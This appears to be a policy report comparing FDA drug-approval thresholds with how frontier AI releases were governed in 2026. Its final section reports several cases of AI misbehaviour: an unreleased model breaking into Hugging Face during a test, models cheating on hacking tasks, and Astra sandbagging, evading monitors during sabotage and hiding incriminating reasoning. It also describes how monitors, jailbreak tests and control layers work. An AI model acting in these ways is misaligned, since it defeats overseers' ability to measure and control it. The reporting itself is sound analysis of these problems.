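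The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In a larger group of 48 conversions through 2023, 19 relied on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. Progression-free survival is often itself a surrogate, so the FDA was sometimes confirming one surrogate with another. The remaining drugs may still have helped patients, since some trials are too small or too short to detect a survival benefit, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses.

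The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of this improvement is probably an illusion, because the data ended in 2023. A drug approved in 2017 was counted only if it was withdrawn within about six years, and slower cases were still unresolved.

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a withdrawal can take when the company resists. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. About 37% of those given the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The surrogate was the length of pregnancy, which the FDA expected to predict the babies' health.

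The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in 2019. Of the women on the drug, 11.0% delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and the babies were no healthier. The choice of surrogate was therefore not the only problem, since the drug also failed to lengthen pregnancy in this trial. The company argued that the drug might still help women at high risk of early birth, because the women in this trial had a much lower risk than those in the first. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested it, and the agency didn't hold a hearing until October 2022. It withdrew approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and four years after the trial failed.

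In this case, the initial approval took effect at once, but correcting it took four years of argument. Congress partly addressed this imbalance in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by giving the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. An AIDS activist quoted in Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 study had regretted that faster access released toxic drugs "without obtaining rigorous data on their clinical efficacy". Confirmatory trials are supposed to supply such data, but they can do so only if someone enforces the requirement to conduct them.

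### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which would give a company a decision on its drug in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as responding to a public health crisis, meeting a large medical need, being made in the United States or being affordable (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

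Besides shortening the deadline, the program let companies submit parts of an application as they finished them and gave them more contact with reviewers. A review team made a recommendation, a council of specialists discussed it with senior officials, and the FDA center responsible for the product made the final decision. The legal standards for safety and effectiveness stayed the same. A faster review under the same standards need not be worse if much of the usual time is spent waiting, but the FDA had not shown that it could cut 8 to 10 months from a normal review without making the review worse.

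Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. His criticism implies that reviewers had been using the time for useful work. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program* describes a public hearing in June 2026 at which drug companies proposed improvements to the program and several other speakers criticized it. Critics also worried about favoritism, because some companies appeared to get vouchers after meeting President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. If so, the speed of a review would depend partly on something unrelated to the drug's risks and benefits.

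By November 12, 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The approved drugs included a gene therapy for inherited hearing loss and Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron. Nine drugs remained in the program. The agency had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the program. A Reuters source said that FDA leaders had told companies the program was not moving forward and that new applications did not advance. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) also describes the program as "quietly shelved". The health department denies this and says the pilot continues while the FDA considers comments from the hearing.

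Career scientists again control the timelines for the nine remaining drugs. The program's council did not vet the two most recent approvals, and one of them, a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as other breakthrough cancer treatments. The 12 approvals therefore can't all be counted as tests of the same fast process.

The 12 drugs are also too few and too recent to show whether the process was safe. Black-box warnings often come years after approval. Even if all 12 had gone through identical reviews, comparing them with ordinary drugs would reveal little. Carpenter's team found severe problems with 5% of drugs approved away from a deadline and 15% of those approved near one. At those rates, the chance of no severe problems among 12 drugs would be 54% and 14%, respectively. Either a clean record or a single withdrawal would therefore be weak evidence about the program's safety.

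### Why a deadline can shift errors

A missed FDA deadline is obvious immediately, but the quality of a decision takes years to emerge, and even then people argue about whether the review was at fault. In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues contrast the loss of funding for missing a deadline, which is certain and quickly enforced, with the damage to the agency's reputation from a bad approval, which is uncertain and poorly measured. An official weighing the two has good reason to put the deadline first, because Congress will check it this year.

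A deadline therefore limits review time but can shift errors to kinds that nobody counts. A hurried reviewer may overlook a side effect, leave a warning off the label, or reject a good drug to meet the deadline. Carpenter's studies include only approved drugs, so they can't show how often deadlines caused such false rejections. The full effect of PDUFA on the FDA's errors could be better or worse than the safety data suggest.

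Adding a safety target would help less than it might seem. If Congress made next year's fees depend on this year's safety withdrawals, the penalty would mostly be for decisions made several years earlier, possibly by different officials. The agency could also reduce the count by delaying withdrawals or warnings. Some measures of safety are available sooner, such as whether an advisory committee met or how long reviewers spent on the label, but these are also proxies, and reviewers could satisfy them without reviewing the drug any better.

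Congress could instead make the penalty less abrupt. If a decision one month late counted slightly against the FDA and a decision a year late counted heavily, a reviewer in month 12 could spend two more weeks on a doubtful label with little penalty, and would still have a reason to hurry in month 13. A target for average review time would work in much the same way. But an agency could meet an average by approving easy drugs very quickly and leaving difficult ones for years. A limit on late decisions helps prevent this.

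In 2008, Carpenter proposed relying less on deadlines and hiring many more full-time reviewers, which would let the FDA do more work in the same time instead of trading thoroughness for speed. This would also cost public money, whereas PDUFA had funded faster reviews by charging the companies that wanted them.

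## Calculating the approval threshold for a drug trial

In the approvals described so far, FDA officials weighed false approvals against delay without putting numbers on either. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, proposed assigning a number to the harm from each error and calculating the approval threshold from those numbers. For pancreatic cancer, their threshold would let through more than a quarter of useless drugs, about eleven times the share that passes the usual threshold.

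### The 2.5% convention

In a typical trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers convert the difference between the groups into a test statistic, which compares it with the difference that chance alone would produce. If the drug does nothing, the statistic follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By convention the trial succeeds if the statistic exceeds 1.96, which happens by luck 2.5% of the time. According to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, conventional trials almost always use this limit. (The more familiar figure of 5% also counts equally extreme results in the wrong direction.)

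The company then enrolls enough patients to give an effective drug a good chance of passing. This chance, called the trial's power, is usually 80% or 90%. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that trial designers borrowed these numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A factory that wrongly scraps a good batch loses some money, whereas wrongly rejecting a drug can lead to deaths, and how many depends on the disease.

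As Harrell stresses in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, the 2.5% is only the chance of a positive result when the drug does nothing. As with the robots' faulty checker, the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on what fraction of the tested drugs work. With 80% power, that share is 3% if half of the tested drugs work and 22% if one in ten does.

### Finding the threshold with the lowest cost

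Bayesian decision analysis multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the lowest total. Here the cost is harm to patients, not money. Leaving aside the patients in the trial itself, the expected cost is

*p*₀*C*₁α + *p*₁*C*₂β

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the prior chances that the drug is useless or effective, meaning the chances before the trial. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of a false approval and a false rejection, and α and β are the rates of those errors. Raising the threshold lowers α and raises β. The total is lowest at the threshold

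*t* = Δ/2 − ln(*p*₁*C*₂ / *p*₀*C*₁) / Δ

where Δ is the amount by which an effective drug shifts the test statistic on average.

Suppose Δ is 2.8, which gives a trial 80% power at the usual threshold. If both errors are equally harmful and the drug is as likely to work as not, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1.4, halfway between the two averages. Then 8.1% of useless drugs and 91.9% of effective ones pass. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drugs, half of which work, at four thresholds. The last two columns give the total harm, counting each false rejection as 1.

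| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Cost if a false approval counts as 1 | Cost if a false approval counts as 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 79 | 18 | 97 | 399 |
| 1.4 | 40 | 40 | 81 | 234 |
| 1.96 | 12.5 | 100 | 113 | 160 |
| 2.4 | 4 | 172 | 176 | 192 |

If approving a useless drug does as much harm as rejecting an effective one, the conventional threshold of 1.96 does about 40% more harm than a threshold of 1.4, because it rejects 60 more of the effective drugs and only 28 more of the useless ones.

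The same rule can be written as a probability threshold. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to approve a drug whenever its chance of working, given the trial's result, is above *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂). If the two errors are equally bad, that means approving any drug that is more likely to work than not. If a false approval is 4.8 times as bad as a false rejection, the drug needs an 83% chance of working.

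### The values implied by a threshold

The calculation also works backwards. In this example, 1.96 is the best threshold only if a false approval is about 4.8 times as bad as a false rejection. An official who defends the convention as the best policy for patients therefore either accepts that ratio, perhaps without having considered it, or disagrees with one of the other assumptions.

The implied ratio depends heavily on the share of tested drugs assumed to work. If only a quarter work, the same threshold implies that a false approval is 1.6 times as bad as a false rejection. If one in ten works, it implies that a false rejection is nearly twice as bad as a false approval. So a critic can't tell from the threshold whether the FDA is too cautious without knowing how many of the drugs that reach a trial work.

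The implied ratio also changes with the size of the trial. At a 2.5% threshold, it is 4.8 for a trial with 80% power, 3.0 with 90% and 1.8 with 95%. Montazerhodjat and Lo object that the ratio should depend on the disease and the drug, not on the size of the trial. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient.

### Thresholds for 25 diseases

Montazerhodjat and Lo's full model chooses the number of patients along with the threshold, so it also counts harm during the trial. Everyone in the treatment group suffers side effects without benefit if the drug is ineffective, and each additional patient delays the drug's arrival for everyone else if it works. For each patient added per group, they set the harm from this delay at 0.004% of the harm from a false rejection, so a trial with 1,000 patients per group loses 4% of the drug's benefit by waiting.

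They estimated the harms from 2010 American data on the burden of disease. They measured a disease's severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by adding its deaths to its years lived with disability, adjusted for how disabling each condition is, and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same formula applied to the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which they used as the harm per patient from any ineffective drug. They assumed that half of all drugs work, and that an effective one improves the average patient's result by an eighth of a standard deviation, enough to put that patient ahead of about 55% of untreated patients.

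| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 2,374 | 1.4% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

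In the pancreatic cancer trial, an effective drug shifts the test statistic by about 2.8, as in the simplified example. But missing an effective drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one, so the threshold falls from 1.4 to 0.587. The rule then approves a drug with as little as a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, the disease burdens each patient less than the side effects do, so the threshold is stricter than the conventional one.

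The best false approval rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for five, but Montazerhodjat and Lo had picked these diseases from the leading causes of early death. The same method would give stricter thresholds for milder diseases. The trials it produces are also large. A conventional trial with 80% power needs 1,005 patients per group to detect the same effect, less than half the method's figure for prostate cancer. Even the pancreatic cancer trial would need 2,054 people, about 9% of all Americans with the disease.

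The journal version, published under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reaches the same conclusion but gives ranges instead of single figures: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These ranges are narrow compared with the effect of changing the prior chance that a drug works. In the 2015 paper, raising that chance from 50% to 60% for a pancreatic cancer drug raises the best false approval rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. The threshold is then slightly below zero, so the FDA would approve a drug even if the patients taking it had done marginally worse than the others.

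Most of that jump comes from a change in the size of the trial. If it still enrolled 1,027 patients per group, the rate would rise only to about 33%. But delaying a drug does more harm when the drug is more likely to work, so the method also shortens the trial. This makes the trial weaker, and the threshold must then be looser to avoid missing effective drugs. If the chance of success were 10% instead, the best rate in a trial of the original size would be about 9%. The 27.9% figure therefore depends on a 50% chance of success, which nobody estimated for this disease.

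### Costs taken from patients' choices

Burden-of-disease data can show how sick people are, but not what risks they would accept to get better. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of people with heart failure. Respondents chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered to them.

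They then considered a hypothetical device that, if it works, gives patients an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it works, it raises the chance of dying within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of complications by 10 points. A false approval exposes patients to these risks with no benefit, while a false rejection denies them the extra year but spares them the risks. Based on the respondents' preferences, a false approval was 3.52 times as bad as a false rejection.

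In a trial with 600 patients per group, the best false approval rate at this ratio is 3.2%, which gives 83.2% power. The usual rate of 2.5% gives 80% power and would be best at a ratio of 4.8. The patients were therefore a little less worried about false approvals than the convention implies.

The result changes sharply with the assumed benefit. If the device adds 0.8 years instead of one, the ratio jumps to 36 and the best rate drops to 0.4%. At 0.7 years, the risks outweigh the benefit even if the device works, so there is no reason to run a trial. The ratio is this sensitive because a full extra year is worth only slightly more than the risks, so a small cut in the benefit removes most of what a false rejection would lose. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the 3.2% as relatively robust, but they base this on varying the death rate from the device. Raising that rate from zero to one percentage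 point lowers the result only from 4.5% to 2.0%.

Patients also differed in how much risk they would accept. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device, the best rate was 9.4%. For a risk-averse group, the method would reject the device without a trial. A regulator has to make one decision for all of them. Cautious patients can decline an approved device, but risk-tolerant patients can't choose a rejected one, which is a reason to give the risk-tolerant group more weight than its size suggests. However, cautious patients can protect themselves only if someone tells them how weak the evidence is.

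### Whose costs, and how to estimate them

People affected by an approval may want different thresholds. Montazerhodjat and Lo give the example of a patient dying of pancreatic cancer, who may worry less about side effects than a drug company that could face lawsuits over them. They suggest that the FDA create an advisory board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by caregivers, doctors, company executives and policymakers, to estimate how much harm each of the two errors does. FDA officials would still make the final decision so that no single group could exploit the system.

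Such a board would have to settle questions that the data leaves open. The cost model counts only health, so it leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs. It also treats everyone with a disease alike. Prostate cancer scores only 0.05 because the formula averages over 3.7 million men, many of whom are in little immediate danger. A man with advanced prostate cancer may be in much the same position as someone with pancreatic cancer, but the calculation sets one of the strictest thresholds for drugs that might treat him. Montazerhodjat and Lo recognize that some of their categories, such as breast cancer, combine different diseases, but they had no separate burden data for the subtypes.

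Other reasonable methods can give different answers. The study described in the UCLA Anderson Review put the best rate for breast cancer drugs at 4.6%, more than three times Montazerhodjat and Lo's figure. The convention is therefore too strict for breast cancer by the study's calculation and too lenient by theirs.

Basing the threshold on patients' own choices avoids some of these problems but introduces others, including conflicts of interest among the survey's funders. Six device manufacturers and the FDA funded the heart failure study, and employees of the FDA and several of the companies were among its authors. The companies would benefit from a looser threshold. The researchers provided a useful safeguard by publishing a spreadsheet that lets anyone change the assumptions and see how much each one affects the result.

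### How companies would respond

The calculation treats the share of effective drugs as fixed, but companies decide which drugs to test, and a looser threshold would change which ones are profitable to test. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and approval is worth $1 billion. Raising the false approval rate from 2.5% to 27.9% would raise the expected revenue from testing a useless drug from $25 million to $279 million, which is enough to make the trial worth running.

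Suppose companies had been testing 100 effective and 100 useless drugs for a disease, and the new threshold leads them to test another 300 useless ones. The FDA would then approve about 112 useless drugs and 99 effective ones. As with the gates on self-modifying systems, the harm depends on both the number of bad proposals and the error rate. If the FDA recalculated the threshold for the new mix, the best rate of approving useless drugs in a trial of the same size would fall to about 14%. But at 14%, testing a useless drug would still bring in $140 million on average for a $100 million trial.

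These figures are invented, and real companies have other reasons to avoid useless drugs, including lawsuits and the loss of doctors' trust. But the example shows that the best threshold for today's drugs may not be the best once companies adapt to it. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention gaming only briefly, in connection with the advisory board.

Part of the answer may be another of their suggestions, that the FDA use its inside knowledge of the industry to set the prior chances. A drug with poor early results would then face a stricter threshold than a promising one for the same disease. But this gives companies a reason to argue over the prior. In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, Gelman (2026) discusses a commentary by Scott Evans and colleagues, who worry that priors chosen by companies would make trials less objective. One of Gelman's readers saw a conflict of interest in letting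 companies choose, and thought the regulator should tell them which prior to use. Gelman replied that a company may choose the prior if it justifies the choice, but agreed that unlimited choice without vetting would be a conflict of interest.

### Trust in the agency

If the FDA followed the pancreatic cancer calculation, it would expect about 22% of the drugs it approved to be useless, under the 2015 paper's assumptions. Each later failure could still look like a blunder, and Carpenter's account of the agency's power suggests that repeated failures would hurt its reputation. The failures would also do more harm if withdrawal were slow, as it was with Makena, because patients would keep taking useless drugs.

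"FDA approved" would also mean different things for different diseases. Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' advocacy group, called for a stable and public standard of evidence across products, review divisions and changes of leadership. The group accepted that companies might gather evidence on rare diseases in unusual ways, but it did not accept "flexibility in whether a drug must be shown to work." It was commenting on the FDA's new Rare Disease Framework Initiative, but its objection also applies to Montazerhodjat and Lo's proposal.

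A published formula could meet part of this demand, because it would be the same for every company and under every commissioner. The present system already makes exceptions. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 despite mixed statistical results and a dispute over whether it worked. With a formula, the agency would at least have had to give its reasons in numbers. A formula would not satisfy people who think every approved drug should meet the same standard of proof, whatever the disease.

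The same standard can block most effective drugs for rare diseases, though. If only 100 patients per group can take part, a drug as effective as those in the 2015 paper has about a 14% chance of passing the FDA's 2.5% threshold. If approving a useless drug is as bad as rejecting an effective one, and a drug is equally likely to be either, the best threshold would approve a third of useless drugs and two-thirds of effective ones. Both thresholds lead to many wrong decisions, and changing the threshold can't make up for the missing evidence.

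### What the FDA's 2026 guidance allows

The FDA's faster programs did not adopt cost-based thresholds. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions of priority review, accelerated approval and two similar programs to suggest a different statistical standard. These programs speed up the review or accept a different measurement, such as tumor size, but don't change an ineffective drug's chance of passing the test.

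The draft guidance of January 2026 leaves more room. It covers trials that use Bayesian statistics for their main conclusion, combining the trial's data with prior information to calculate the probability that a drug works. A company can propose a rule of the form

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

where *d* is the size of the benefit, *a* is the smallest benefit that counts and *c* is the required probability. The FDA describes three ways to choose these numbers. A company can set them so that a useless drug still passes only 2.5% of the time. It can decide directly what chance of error is acceptable, for example by requiring a 98% probability that the drug works. Or it can take account of risks, the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments, and choose the rule that minimizes expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one.

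This last option is essentially Montazerhodjat and Lo's method, so the draft does allow a threshold based on losses. But it covers the idea in one paragraph, without an example or any indication of who should set the losses. The past uses it lists are mostly trials that borrowed information from earlier studies or other groups of patients. For instance, the makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections approved in 2022, combined data from their final trial with data from an earlier one. Borrowing data changes the estimate of whether a drug works, but it doesn't change how sure the FDA needs to be, as setting losses would.

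The draft isn't binding, and a company would need the agency's agreement before departing from the 2.5% limit. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) interprets the draft mainly as a demand that companies justify their success criteria and priors, not just as permission to use Bayesian methods. The option to depart from 2.5% also doesn't clearly extend to the trials in the 2015 paper, which apply Bayesian reasoning only to the design. They use an ordinary statistical test, and the guidance keeps 2.5% as the norm for those.

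### What people must still supply

Once the inputs are fixed, the calculation determines the approval threshold and, in the full version, the number of patients. A regulator who sets the relative weight of the two errors has to accept the resulting false approval rate, just as a developer who fixes the penalty weight instead of the limit on harm has to accept the resulting harm. For pancreatic cancer, the false approval rate could be 27.9% or 51.2%.

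People also decide which outcomes the model includes. Montazerhodjat and Lo's version has only two kinds of drug, one that works by a set amount and one that only causes side effects. It leaves out drugs that help some patients and harm others, and drugs like thalidomide, whose harm is far worse than average. They note that a regulator could replace 0.07, the average harm from side effects, with an estimate for the particular drug from earlier trials. But early trials can easily miss a rare injury, and the calculation would then give it no weight.

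## Who decides on frontier AI releases in 2026

The companies that build frontier models mostly write their own standards and judge for themselves whether a model meets them, whereas a company selling a new drug has to meet a standard the FDA sets. State laws require AI companies to publish their standards, and in June 2026 the US government twice intervened to restrict a model. But neither the laws nor the interventions set a maximum level of risk.

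### The companies' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one calls for.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the directors.

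Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report, which OpenAI denies, that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for this work.

According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal body to approve a safety case before any broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that a model is safe enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

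The companies also choose how to measure harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to satisfy California and European Union rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore count under the second framework but not the first.

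Some of the thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic admits that one of its own, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company counts it as crossed if the rate of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If the effective computing power behind models normally grows 9-fold each year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. If a model has crossed this threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information, outside review of the report becomes compulsory. Otherwise the policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

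No company has turned its limit into a single number. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but its policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. An optimizer like the one in Safe RLHF needs a numerical limit, so it couldn't enforce these rules as written.

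### When competitors have weaker safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company abandoned this approach in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence.

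The commitments that remain depend on where competitors stand.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
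| Competitors are close and some have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last case is probably the most dangerous, and Anthropic has promised the least about it. However, it has added a requirement that the board and the trust both approve the risk report if an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

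When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This dependence on other companies is a good reason to want common rules, but a company could also use it as a reason not to adopt such measures first.

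Marginal risk can be misleading. Suppose 100 attackers would succeed with help from any unguarded model. The first developer to release one causes 100 attacks. A second release adds almost none, because the attackers already have what they need, so it looks nearly harmless. But if the first developer then adds safeguards, the attackers switch to the second model. Each developer can truthfully say that fixing its own model would change little, and the limit on harm moves towards whatever the least careful developer allows. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

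### How OpenAI released a model it rated critical

GPT-6 Astra has been the hardest test so far of OpenAI's framework. Under the 2025 rules, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

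During a test in the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework itself. It restarted that run on August 28.

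On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

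These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't publish a refusal rate that Astra had to reach. Whether 8.5% is acceptable depends on how many of those requests the separate classifiers and monitors would stop, and on how much damage the rest could do. The company began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility that the model was Critical. The framework slowed the release, but OpenAI decided both what safeguards a Critical model needed and whether Astra had them.

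OpenAI accepted some false rejections in return. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, even some unrelated to security. At first, it offered the most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also hold back some agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts flagged as high-risk.

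### AI models that help to evaluate AI models

AI systems already do part of the work that release decisions depend on. OpenAI said that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that automated attackers searched for jailbreaks before release.

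In the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August, AI selects the events that staff see, and staff decide how to respond. Small classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If those find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When customers use Astra, similar classifiers can stop a task without waiting for anyone at OpenAI.

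Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Anthropic plans to use AI to search records of its AI development for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or models.

The main danger is that the evidence becomes less reliable as the models improve. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the monitors failed to catch it. Astra could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage the researchers had requested. A model that did this unprompted could look less capable than it is, and OpenAI might then choose safeguards that are too weak, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in.

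This makes one of OpenAI's favorable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehavior may have been harder to detect. The hacking test supports the first explanation because it checked for attempts to reach forbidden targets. But it covers only one kind of misbehavior, and a model that detected the test might have avoided those targets for that reason.

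Anthropic anticipates the same problem. Once AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and Anthropic recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Neither company has given an AI system formal power to approve releases. But executives who rely on AI-written tests and AI-filtered alarms have already delegated some of the judgment, because they can't weigh dangers that those systems never reported.

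### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

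Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these duties sets an acceptable level of risk. In its document for complying with SB 53, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but the company decides what is acceptable by weighing the scale and probability of harm against its safeguards. Its legal department oversees changes to the document, and it presents important changes to a board committee.

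The laws largely adopted a form that the companies had invented. GovAI points out that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Publishing the frameworks still helps, because outsiders can notice when a company weakens or breaks a promise. But an auditor who can check only whether a company followed its own rules has no basis for objecting if the rules are too loose.

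### The federal interventions of June 2026

In May, President Trump withdrew an order on frontier models hours before he was due to sign it because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. The version he signed in June provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing and leaves officials to develop the tests that determine which models it covers. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing this way, because the order doesn't invoke any law that would permit it.

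On June 12, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently triggered the action, and criticizes the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

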